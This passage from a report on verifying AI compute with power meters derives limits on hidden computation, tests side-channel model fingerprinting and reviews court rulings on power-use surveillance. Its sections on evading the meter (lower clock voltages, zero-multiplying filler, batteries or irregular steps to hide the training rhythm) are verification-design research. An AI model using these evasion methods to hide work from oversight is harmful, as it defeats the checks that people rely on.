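| 20% | 0.69 | 1.60 | 0.69 |
| 42% | 1.16 | 1.16 | 1.16 |
| 70% | 1.75 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 90% | 2.18 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

The worst case for the verifier is where the two limits meet. Setting 2.14h + 0.26 equal to 2 − 2h gives h ≈ 0.42 and a hidden share of 1.16. The share can exceed 1 only because the machine's capacity is measured in 16-bit operations and the hidden operations are 8-bit.

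The table suggests that a verifier might do better by requiring operators to keep their chips busy with declared work. This would be hard because real programs fall short of a chip's published speed. The team's 16-bit test programs reached only 79% of it.

### How realistic the limit is

1.16 is an upper limit, and no one has shown that an operator could reach it. It combines the lowest energy use for declared work, the lowest overhead and the lowest energy use for hidden work, and a real chip may not achieve all three at once. Hidden programs would also run below the published speed, and at the speeds the team measured, the limit would be 0.91.

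Kimpson and colleagues also tried to cheat the test themselves, to find a lower limit on the worst case. On a real A100, they hid work equal to 0.41 of the machine's declared-format capacity while staying less than 1% under the energy the test allowed. For the same amount of declared work, the formula gives a limit of 0.72, so they hid a little over half of what the formula allows. The true worst case for this chip is between 0.41 and 1.16.

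These figures do not establish how much an operator would gain from the hidden work. The team measured the 0.51 pJ figure by adding increasing amounts of hidden work to a fixed job and recording the rise in energy. The added work multiplied zeros, which takes very little energy but computes nothing of value. The team also doubts that anyone could train a leading model in 8-bit integer format. If the hidden work has to be 16-bit, it uses at least 0.76 pJ per operation and runs no faster than the declared work, and the limit falls from 1.16 to 0.66.

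Other simplifications may make 1.16 too low. The operator controls the clock, but the experiments covered only a narrow range of clock speeds, so the real spread in energy use could be wider. The readings also came from the chip's own energy counter. A meter on the supply cable would include losses in the power supplies and electricity for cooling, which would add to the uncertain overhead.

These limits matter for the RAND proposal by Baker and colleagues, which uses power meters mainly to estimate a site's total computing. Even with a perfect meter and a truthful declaration, that estimate could miss hidden work equal to 41% of capacity, and perhaps much more.

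### What further checks and assumptions add

The RAND proposal does not rely on the meter alone, and Kimpson and colleagues calculated how the limit falls as a verifier learns or assumes more. Each row of the table keeps the conditions above it:

| Added check or assumption | Most hidden work |
|---|---|
| The declared work ran in its declared number format | 1.16 |
| The verifier re-runs the declared work and measures its energy cost | 0.34 |
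| The hidden work costs at least as much as two measured examples of language-model computing | 0.071 |
| The chip never returns to its cold, idle state during the period | 0.059 |

Re-running the declared work helps because the verifier no longer has to allow for every energy use between 1.10 and 2.19 pJ per operation. The verifier's chips will still differ slightly from the operator's. Four A100s of the same model agreed to within 2 to 3%, and the team assumed a remaining uncertainty of 0.05 pJ per operation. If the uncertainty were 0.2 pJ, which might be more realistic for chips from different makers, the limit would be about 0.54 instead of 0.34.

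For this step, the verifier also needs to know the clock speed of the operator's chips. Otherwise the operator could run the same job at a lower voltage and save energy for hidden work, and the limit would stay at about 1. The verifier could in principle read the clock speed from signed chip data, have the operator lock it, or measure it with an antenna beside the rack. Kimpson and colleagues say none of these methods is ready for use.

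The next reduction, from 0.34 to 0.071, comes from assuming that the cheater is doing useful work and that useful work takes much more energy than multiplying zeros. The team took one layer of Pythia-6.9B, an open language model, converted most of its calculations to 8-bit format and ran it on real text. The layer used 2.54 and 3.21 pJ per operation in the two arrangements they tested, about five or six times as much as multiplying zeros. An operator who wants useful results from a language model might need about this much energy. But two arrangements of one layer do not show that all useful work needs at least that much, and an operator with a good reason to hide would look for methods that use less.

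When the limit is 0.059, about 70% of the remaining uncertainty comes from the overhead. A trusted sensor that measured the overhead directly could halve the limit to 0.030.

Even if a limit of 0.059 held for each of 10,000 A100s, the operator could still hide up to about 5 × 10²³ operations in a month, roughly as many as it took to train Covenant-72B. The team has not worked out a limit for many chips together. The operator could divide the declared work unevenly among the chips, and they would share cooling and power equipment, which makes the overhead harder to assign.

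### Recognising a model from a list

Some experiments seem to show that a chip's power use can reveal far more than how much work it is doing, including which model it is running. *Energon* (Chaudhuri, Shukla and colleagues, 2025) describes a scenario in which two cloud customers share one GPU. The cloud company can divide the chip's memory and processors between them, but both can still read the same power and temperature sensors. One customer might use these readings to learn about the other's model.

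The team measured the power use and temperature of an NVIDIA A40, a data-centre GPU, about seven times a second. They ran eight language models from four families and eight image-recognition models, also from four families, and made 100 two-minute recordings of each model. They then trained a neural network to classify the recordings, using 80% of them for training and the rest for testing.

It identified the model's family with an average accuracy of 89% for language models and 84.75% for image models. When the team already knew the family, further networks always correctly predicted the number of layers or attention heads (parallel units that relate parts of the input to each other). The accuracy for identifying the family was still 89.25% when the GPU was also multiplying matrices for another program.

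These are strong results for such slow readings, but the task was easier than it sounds. Four of the eight language models belonged to the T5 family, so always answering "T5" would have been right half the time. The perfect scores came from choosing among only a few possible answers. The four T5 models have 8, 12, 16 and 32 attention heads, so a network could get the number right just by recognising which of the four was running. Another family had only two models to choose between. Larger models tended to draw more power and heat the chip faster, which would be enough to tell many of them apart.

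The laboratory conditions also helped. The team let the GPU cool to 28°C before each recording, because a warmer chip draws more power. They did not test the networks on any model outside the list, and a network that can only choose from a list will misidentify such a model. Jain and colleagues' system for managing GPU power made this kind of error when it matched a new language model to a physics simulation.

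A cloud customer may still have reason to worry. Chaudhuri and colleagues used the architectural details to build imitations of two image models, then altered pictures to fool the imitations. On average, about 94% of these attacks also fooled the originals. NVIDIA responded that companies should switch off the sensor readings where security matters most.

In *HAWC-Leak*, Chowdhury, Kim and colleagues (2026) used much finer traces but did not try to tell AI models apart. They connected a probe directly to the internal power supply of a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip whose circuits a user can rearrange. Their classifier distinguished five activities: two kinds of encryption, a hash function, one small image-processing network and idling. It was trained on about 10,000 recordings of each activity and made no mistakes on about 100 test recordings of each.

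Chowdhury and colleagues warn that perfect accuracy may mean the classifier had fitted the details of their experiment too closely. Only one circuit was calculating at a time. The test recordings of the image network used the same four pictures as the training recordings. The length of the recordings varied with the activity, from 130 readings for one kind of encryption to 24,500 for the other, so the classifier may have learned some differences in how the recordings were made as well as differences in the activity.

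Both experiments are good evidence that a verifier can use power measurements to distinguish a few known jobs on a known chip. They don't show how to identify an unfamiliar model in a data centre, where the operator can change the software, the clock speed and the number of requests the chip handles at once.

### Purpose, data and results

An observer who correctly identified the model would still not know what it was being used for. Suppose a developer fine-tunes the same model twice, once on cookbooks and once on instructions for attacking computer networks. If the batches have the same size and shape, the chips perform the same operations in the same order both times. The power traces will differ slightly because the numbers differ. To identify the text from those differences, an observer would need to know how each kind of text affects that model's power use. None of the GPU experiments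 described so far has shown that this is possible.

Very small devices are a limited exception. Sanjaya and Mishra (2026), in *Power Side-Channel Membership Inference Attack on Embedded Machine Learning*, tested whether a microcontroller's power use could reveal that a particular picture had been in a model's training data. A model is often more confident about examples it learned from, and the calculations that produce that confidence slightly affect power use. The researchers fed pictures to two kinds of microcontroller and measured their power use 105 million times a second.

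The method's score is how often it would rank a picture from the training data above one from outside it, where guessing gives 0.5. Scores ranged from 0.58 to 0.91, with the highest coming from a model that had largely memorised its 2,000 training pictures. That model was correct on 94% of its training pictures but only 19% of new ones. Even in the best case, if the attacker accepted wrongly flagging one in 100 outside pictures as training data, the method found only 22% of the training pictures.

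An attacker would also need to hold the device, know the model's design, own an identical device and have similar data to practise on. Most importantly, the attacker must already have the picture, because the method only tests a guess that the model learned from a particular example and cannot list what the model learned from.

A trace also does not show whether anyone keeps the result. In Kimpson's test of the signature check, the current flowing into a GPU did not reveal whether a training run kept its updates or discarded them. A trace does not show whether the operator had permission, who will use the finished model, or whether a test of dangerous abilities is for safety research or an attempt to exploit them. West Midlands Police had the same problem in Sandwell, where they correctly detected heavy electricity use but found computers instead of cannabis.

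### Why the type of work can be easier to infer than the amount

A meter could distinguish training from inference and still miss a machine's worth of hidden operations, because identifying the type of workload and detecting hidden operations use different parts of the trace.

Suppose two GPUs each use 4,000 joules in ten seconds. One draws a steady 400 W, and the other switches between 500 W and 300 W every half second. A meter that reports only total energy gives the same figure for both, but a trace with several readings a second shows the difference. The repeated swing could come from training steps.

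If the verifier's estimate of the energy per operation is wrong by a factor of two, any count of operations will be too, but the swing in power will still repeat once a second. A meter that reads 10% too high or a constant cooling load would also distort the count without changing the timing. The tracker for facility meters and Gargiulo and Kulp's classifier both rely on relative changes in the trace, so neither needs to know how much energy an operation uses.

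Type is also simpler to infer than amount, because the detector only has to choose among a few categories rather than estimate a number on a continuous scale.

The rhythm of a power trace gives some information about the amount of computation, because it shows how many steps a training run has completed. At 0.9 steps a second, a day of training comes to about 78,000 steps. But the number of operations in each step depends on the size of the model and the batch, and a small model with large batches could have the same rhythm as a large model with small ones.

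Hiding the type of work can also take more computing, because the operator has to disturb the training run's schedule to hide its rhythm. Changing the energy per operation doesn't require changing when the chips start and stop. In small-scale tests by Kimpson and colleagues, runs that varied the work in each step needed 93 to 267% more computing to reach the same result.

This advantage depends on the work having a distinctive rhythm. Other loads with a similar cycle can set off the same detector, and a battery or a different training method can weaken or remove the rhythm. Apart from losses, these changes leave the total energy the same, because a battery eventually has to return what it stores.

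Total energy and the rhythm of the power trace might work better together. The limit on hidden work fell most when the verifier had more detail about the jobs, either from re-running the declared ones or from assuming that the hidden ones resembled a language model. If the rhythm gave independent evidence of what kind of job was running, the verifier could calculate the limit from the energy that kind of job uses, instead of allowing for the chip's least energy-intensive operation. Kimpson and colleagues considered only total energy, so they did not test this combination.

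## Court rulings on inferring activity from power use

Courts have decided who may measure a building's energy use and who may see the results. Most of the cases concern homes where police suspected someone of growing cannabis under electric lamps. None of the cases below is about a data centre, but they give some idea of how judges might treat a meter on one.

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution protects people against "unreasonable searches and seizures". Judges first ask whether the government carried out a search. If it didn't, the amendment does not apply and officials need no justification. If it did, they ask whether the search was reasonable, which for a home usually means that the police needed a warrant.

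### The heat from a house in Oregon

In 1991 William Elliott, a federal agent, suspected that Danny Kyllo was growing marijuana at home in Florence, Oregon. At 3:20 one morning in January 1992, Elliott and a colleague pointed a thermal imager at the building from a parked car. A few minutes of scanning showed that the garage roof and a side wall were hotter than the rest of the home, and that the home was much warmer than its neighbours. A judge issued a search warrant based on the scan, utility bills and tips from informants, and agents found more than 100 plants.

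The U.S. Supreme Court ruled five to four in *Kyllo v. United States* (2001) that the scan was itself a search. Justice Antonin Scalia wrote for the majority that officials search a home when they use a device "not in general public use" to learn details they could otherwise have learned only by going inside. Such a search normally requires a warrant.

The government had argued that the imager detected only heat leaving the building and revealed nothing intimate. Scalia replied that a powerful microphone also picks up only sound leaving a house. He wrote that in a home "all details are intimate details", and that even this crude imager might show when somebody took a sauna each night. The majority also wanted a rule that would cover the more powerful devices then in development.

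Justice John Paul Stevens, writing for the four dissenters, thought the agents had only measured heat on the outside of a house and drawn a conclusion from it, as a neighbour could by noticing where snow melted first. He also called the "general public use" test "somewhat perverse", because people would lose protection as intrusive devices became more common.

The Court sent the case back for a lower court to decide whether the warrant was valid without the scan. *Kyllo* limits what officials may measure from outside a home, but it leaves open what they may do with records that a utility already holds, because the Court did not rule on the utility bills.

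### Naperville's 15-minute readings

The city of Naperville, Illinois, owns its electricity utility. With an $11 million federal grant, the city replaced residents' meters, which it had read once a month, with smart meters that recorded consumption every 15 minutes, or about 2,900 times a month. It kept the readings for up to three years. Residents could ask for meters without wireless transmitters, but those meters collected the same data.

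A group of residents sued the city of Naperville, alleging that its smart-meter readings showed when people were at home, when they slept and ate, and which appliances they used. In *Naperville Smart Meter Awareness v. City of Naperville* (2018), the Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin, ruled that collecting the readings was a search, but a reasonable one.

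The judges compared the meter readings with the thermal image in Kyllo to decide whether collecting the readings was a search. The image showed only that something was giving off a lot of heat. With months of readings and a library of appliance signatures, police could infer the use of grow lamps more confidently, and in many homes at once. The judges also held that smart meters were not yet in general public use, because only part of a specialised industry had adopted them.

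The case never went to trial, so the judges had to assume that the residents' allegations were true. They cited academic studies but heard no evidence on how accurately anyone could identify activities from Naperville's own data. The city's meter readings were far enough apart to hide short events such as a kettle boiling, so a trial might have shown that the data revealed less than the residents alleged.

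Naperville also relied on the third-party doctrine, a rule that people lose their expectation of privacy in information they voluntarily share with somebody else. The judges rejected this argument because the city itself collected the data, so there was no third party, and because residents had to accept the meter to get electricity, which the judges did not consider a voluntary choice. They distinguished the case from an earlier one in another circuit, *United States v. McIntyre* (2011), in which police had obtained traditional meter readings from a utility without a warrant.

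The search was nonetheless reasonable, for reasons that had more to do with the city's purpose than with the data:

- Employees of the utility collected and reviewed the readings, with no intention of prosecuting anybody.
- Nobody entered the homes.
- There was little risk of prosecution, since using a lot of electricity was not a crime and the city had promised not to give the data to police without a warrant or court order.
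- The meters helped the utility restore power after failures, cut its labour costs and charge less at times of low demand.

The judges warned that their conclusion could change if a city collected readings at shorter intervals, or if police or officials outside the utility could get the data more easily. They added that Naperville could have avoided the dispute by giving residents a genuine chance to consent.

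The first half of the ruling may also be fragile. Kerr (2018) pointed out in *Public Utility's Recording of Home Energy Consumption Every 15 Minutes* that collecting such readings counts as a search only until smart meters come into general public use, and most American electricity meters are now smart meters. A later court could decide that the technology has become ordinary, which is the weakness Stevens saw in the test. Or it could decide that householders' familiarity with the meters does not mean the public routinely uses them to watch other people's homes.

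### Billing records and an ammeter in Canada

Canada's constitution also protects people against unreasonable search, and Canadian courts ask whether a person could reasonably expect the information to stay private. In *R. v. Plant* (1993), Calgary police had used a computer terminal linked to the city utility's records to look up a suspected cannabis grower's electricity use, which was about four times that of comparable homes.

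The Supreme Court of Canada held that the police did not need a warrant to check records of how much electricity someone used. The majority said that the constitution protects a "biographical core" of personal information, and that these records revealed too little about a person's life to belong to it. Justice Beverley McLachlin disagreed on this point because the records could help an outsider work out how many people lived in a house and what they were probably doing there.

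Seventeen years later, the same court considered a more detailed record of power use. Police in Alberta suspected that Daniel Gomboc was growing cannabis at home and asked the electricity company to install a digital recording ammeter on the supply line. DWW's *Supreme Court of Canada Considers Privacy of Utility Customer Data* explains that this device records power use over time, which can reveal the 12- or 18-hour light cycles growers typically use. The police had no warrant for the ammeter but used its data to get a warrant to search the house.

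In the Supreme Court of Canada's *R. v. Gomboc (D.J.)* (2010), seven of the nine judges sided with the police. They did not agree on what the ammeter had revealed:

| Judges | View of the data | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Deschamps, Charron, Rothstein, Cromwell | It showed electricity use but no intimate details of life in the home | No reasonable expectation of privacy |
| Abella, Binnie, LeBel | It allowed inferences about activity in the home, which is normally private | No reasonable expectation of privacy, because of a provincial regulation |
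| McLachlin, Fish | It gave police private information about activity in the home | The police needed a warrant |

The first group held that the data did not concern "intimate or core personal activities", a phrase quoted in the legal commentary *Power to disclose* (2010). The pattern of power use was strong evidence that someone was growing cannabis, but the group thought the police could learn little else from it about the people in the house.

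The regulation mattered to both groups in the majority. It let Alberta's electricity companies give customer information to police investigating an offence, unless the customer had expressly asked them to keep it confidential. Gomboc had made no such request, and this was decisive for Abella's group. McLachlin, by then Chief Justice, and Fish objected that ordinary customers would not know about the regulation and could not be expected to give up their privacy through it.

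Although Gomboc lost, five of the nine judges thought that a detailed power trace could reveal private activity in a home. A similar case in a province without such a regulation might end differently. The ammeter also differed from Naperville's meters in that the company installed it only because the police asked.

### Searching whole districts in Sacramento

The Sacramento Municipal Utility District (SMUD), a public utility in California, has about 650,000 customers. For around a decade, police regularly asked it for lists of all the customers in a zip code who used a lot of electricity. They hoped to find homes where people were growing illegal amounts of cannabis.

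The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights organisation, represented residents who sued to stop this. According to EFF, SMUD gave police more than 33,000 tips, or about one for every 20 customers. The programme used both monthly totals and hourly readings, a coarse power trace in which police asked SMUD to look for particular consumption patterns.

An October 2015 request, listed in EFF's *AALN v SMUD* (2025), was for "Houses/warehouses" in five zip codes that used more than 5,000 kilowatt-hours (kWh) a month (the form has "kilowatts", presumably by mistake). A server like Brookhaven's would use about 5,800 kWh a month if it trained a language model around the clock, so a building that housed one could have ended up on that list.

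EFF reports that the threshold later fell, from 7,000 kWh a month in 2014 to 2,800 kWh in 2023. The lower figure is an average of 3.8 kW, roughly three times what a typical American home uses. SMUD's own analysts acknowledged that a large house, air conditioning or a heat pump could explain that much use.

One of those mistakes involved Alfonso Nguyen's home. In *Declaration of Alfonso Nguyen in Support of Petition for Writ of Mandate*, Nguyen (2025) describes a spinal injury that makes it hard to regulate body temperature. The household therefore ran electric heating or air conditioning almost constantly, and Nguyen charged an electric wheelchair at home. In May 2020, two sheriff's deputies arrived without a warrant, said that SMUD had reported high electricity use, and accused Nguyen of growing marijuana. When Nguyen refused to let them in, one deputy put a hand over a holstered gun. A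 few years earlier, deputies had pushed their way in, searched the house and found nothing.

As in the Sandwell raid, the heavy electricity use was real but unrelated to the suspected crime. One household's case does not show how often the tips were wrong, and EFF's summary of the ruling gives no error rate.

The choice of whom to investigate may also have been biased. EFF's *Asian American Liberation Network v. SMUD, et al* alleges that a SMUD analyst avoided searching a predominantly white neighbourhood and that a police official removed non-Asian names from one list. The city levied nearly $100 million in fines over two years under its rules on growing cannabis at home, and more than 85% of those fines went to owners of Asian descent.

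### What the Sacramento court decided

The residents argued that the programme violated the search-and-seizure clause of California's constitution and section 8381 of the state's Public Utilities Code, which requires public utilities to keep customers' electricity data confidential. SMUD relied on an exception for an "ongoing investigation". It also argued, in its *Opposition to Petitioners' Verified Writ of Mandate* (2025), that customers have no reasonable expectation of privacy in the amount of electricity they use.

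In November 2025 Judge Shelleyanne Chang ruled that regular requests for data on whole zip codes, with no report or other evidence of a particular crime, were not an ongoing investigation, so SMUD had broken the confidentiality law. According to EFF's *Motion for Attorney's Fees and Costs* (2026), the judge also did not accept SMUD's arguments that it owned the data and that customers had consented to the searches.

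The Sacramento County Superior Court's *Judgment Granting in Part and Denying in Part Peremptory Writ of Mandate* (2026), dated 8 January, granted relief to Nguyen and another resident, Khurshid Khoja. It rejected the constitutional claim and all claims against the city and its police chief, and found that the community organisation that had joined the two residents had no standing to sue.

The court's order to SMUD, the *Preemptory Writ of Mandate* (2026), is also narrow. SMUD must stop using the investigation exception to give police customer information by zip code when there is no ongoing investigation. The order does not prevent police from seeking one customer's records in a genuine investigation, or SMUD from collecting hourly readings for its own purposes.

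EFF disagreed with the constitutional ruling, arguing that the judge had missed the main problem, SMUD's analysis of detailed meter data at the request of police. EFF also told other Californian utilities that they could not disclose such data without evidence of a particular crime. The court's reasoning may persuade other judges, but a trial court's ruling does not bind them.

SMUD said it would "happily comply" with the decision. There was no public sign of an appeal by early December 2026, and California's longest ordinary deadline for filing one, 180 days after the judgment, had passed in July. In March, EFF and its co-counsel asked the court for about $2.1 million in legal fees.

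### Four facts behind the different results

| Case | Detail of the data | Who wanted it | Premises | Consent | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Kyllo* | One thermal scan lasting a few minutes | Federal agents | Home | No | A search, normally requiring a warrant |
| *Plant* | Consumption totals | Police | Home | Not sought | No warrant needed |
| *Gomboc* | Power use over time | Police | Home | Customer had not opted out | No warrant needed |
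| *Naperville* | Every 15 minutes | City utility | Homes | No real choice | A reasonable search |
| Sacramento | Monthly totals and hourly readings | Police | Mainly homes | Court did not accept that customers had consented | Illegal under state law |

Courts did not always give more detailed data more protection. The ammeter in *Gomboc* recorded far more detail than the billing records in *Plant*, yet the police won both cases. In Sacramento, the police lost even though much of the screening used monthly totals. This is partly because Canadian and Californian law differ, and partly because the Canadian police already suspected a particular person, while the Sacramento police used the data to find suspects.

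The ruling in *Naperville* also depended heavily on who wanted the data. The judges accepted frequent readings because the utility wanted them to run the grid, but the same readings might have been unlawful if the police had requested them. Consent could have settled that case, but the courts disagreed about what counts as consent. The Canadian majority gave weight to a customer's failure to opt out, while the Seventh Circuit doubted that buying electricity from the only supplier was a choice.

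### What follows for data centres

American businesses have less Fourth Amendment protection than homes. In *Dow Chemical Co. v. United States* (1986), the Supreme Court ruled that environmental officials could photograph a chemical plant from the air without a warrant. Writing for the Court in *Kyllo*, Scalia distinguished that case because an industrial complex "does not share the Fourth Amendment sanctity of the home".

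Businesses still have some protection, because the Court held in *See v. City of Seattle* (1967) that inspectors usually need a warrant to enter the private parts of commercial premises if the owner refuses. These warrants are easier to get than criminal warrants, since inspectors can rely on a neutral plan for choosing sites and don't need evidence that the owner has broken the law.

Officials can sometimes inspect businesses in closely regulated industries without a warrant. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Court said it had recognised only four such industries: selling alcohol, dealing in firearms, mining and running a car scrapyard. It refused to add hotels, even though they need licences and must follow many rules. Requiring data centres to have a licence might therefore not be enough to allow inspections without a warrant.

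All of that is settled law, but applying it to a power meter would mean arguing by analogy. A government lawyer could compare a sensor on the grid side of a data centre to the camera above the chemical plant, since both collect information from outside. The operator's lawyer could reply that a meter taking two readings a second, the minimum for Kimpson and colleagues' tracker, samples 1,800 times as often as Naperville's meters and might reveal when a company was training a model. A current probe on a GPU would be harder to compare with aerial photography, because installing it requires entering the building.

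An operator's consent would avoid much of this argument. A government could make metering a condition of a licence, or a utility could include it in a connection agreement, as some grid companies already do with limits on power swings. In November 2026, when two possible data-centre projects were at the feasibility stage, SMUD held a public meeting on how to serve large customers, according to CBS News' *SMUD discusses policies for large data centers*.

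The agreement would need to state that the readings may be used to check AI training. The *Naperville* judges relied heavily on the separation between the utility and the police, and in Sacramento the illegal step was sharing the data, not collecting it. A regulator who quietly obtained readings that a utility had collected to protect the grid could face similar objections. The order against SMUD refers to customers in general, so it may also protect the warehouses on the police's lists, and perhaps a data centre on such a list.

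An operator that rents its machines to other companies might consent to a meter that also reveals something about those companies' work. The *Naperville* judges doubted that householders give up their privacy by buying electricity, but a company that signs a contract with a cloud provider has more choice. The courts in these cases did not decide whether that company could object to the meter.

Using foreign inspectors under an international agreement would raise a further problem, which the United States has already dealt with under the treaty banning chemical weapons. The law implementing that treaty requires the government to seek the owner's consent for an inspection of a private site, and to get a warrant if the owner refuses. A treaty on AI could use the same arrangement, though waiting for a warrant would give an operator time to stop a hidden training run.

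Reporting rules are less intrusive but much less informative. A 2024 European Union regulation requires most data centres with at least 500 kW of computing equipment to report their energy use every year, along with figures such as water use. An annual total could help a regulator notice a large site, but it doesn't show how power use rises and falls during training. In the United States, the dispute over the Energy Information Administration's survey of cryptocurrency miners showed that even a request for consumption figures can fail if the agency uses the wrong procedure.

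Training spread across private homes, as may have happened with Pluralis-8B, would be the hardest case both legally and technically. Fast meters installed to look for it would also reveal when residents cook, heat their homes and sleep. Because the meters would measure activity inside the home, American officials would probably need a warrant for each home under *Kyllo*.
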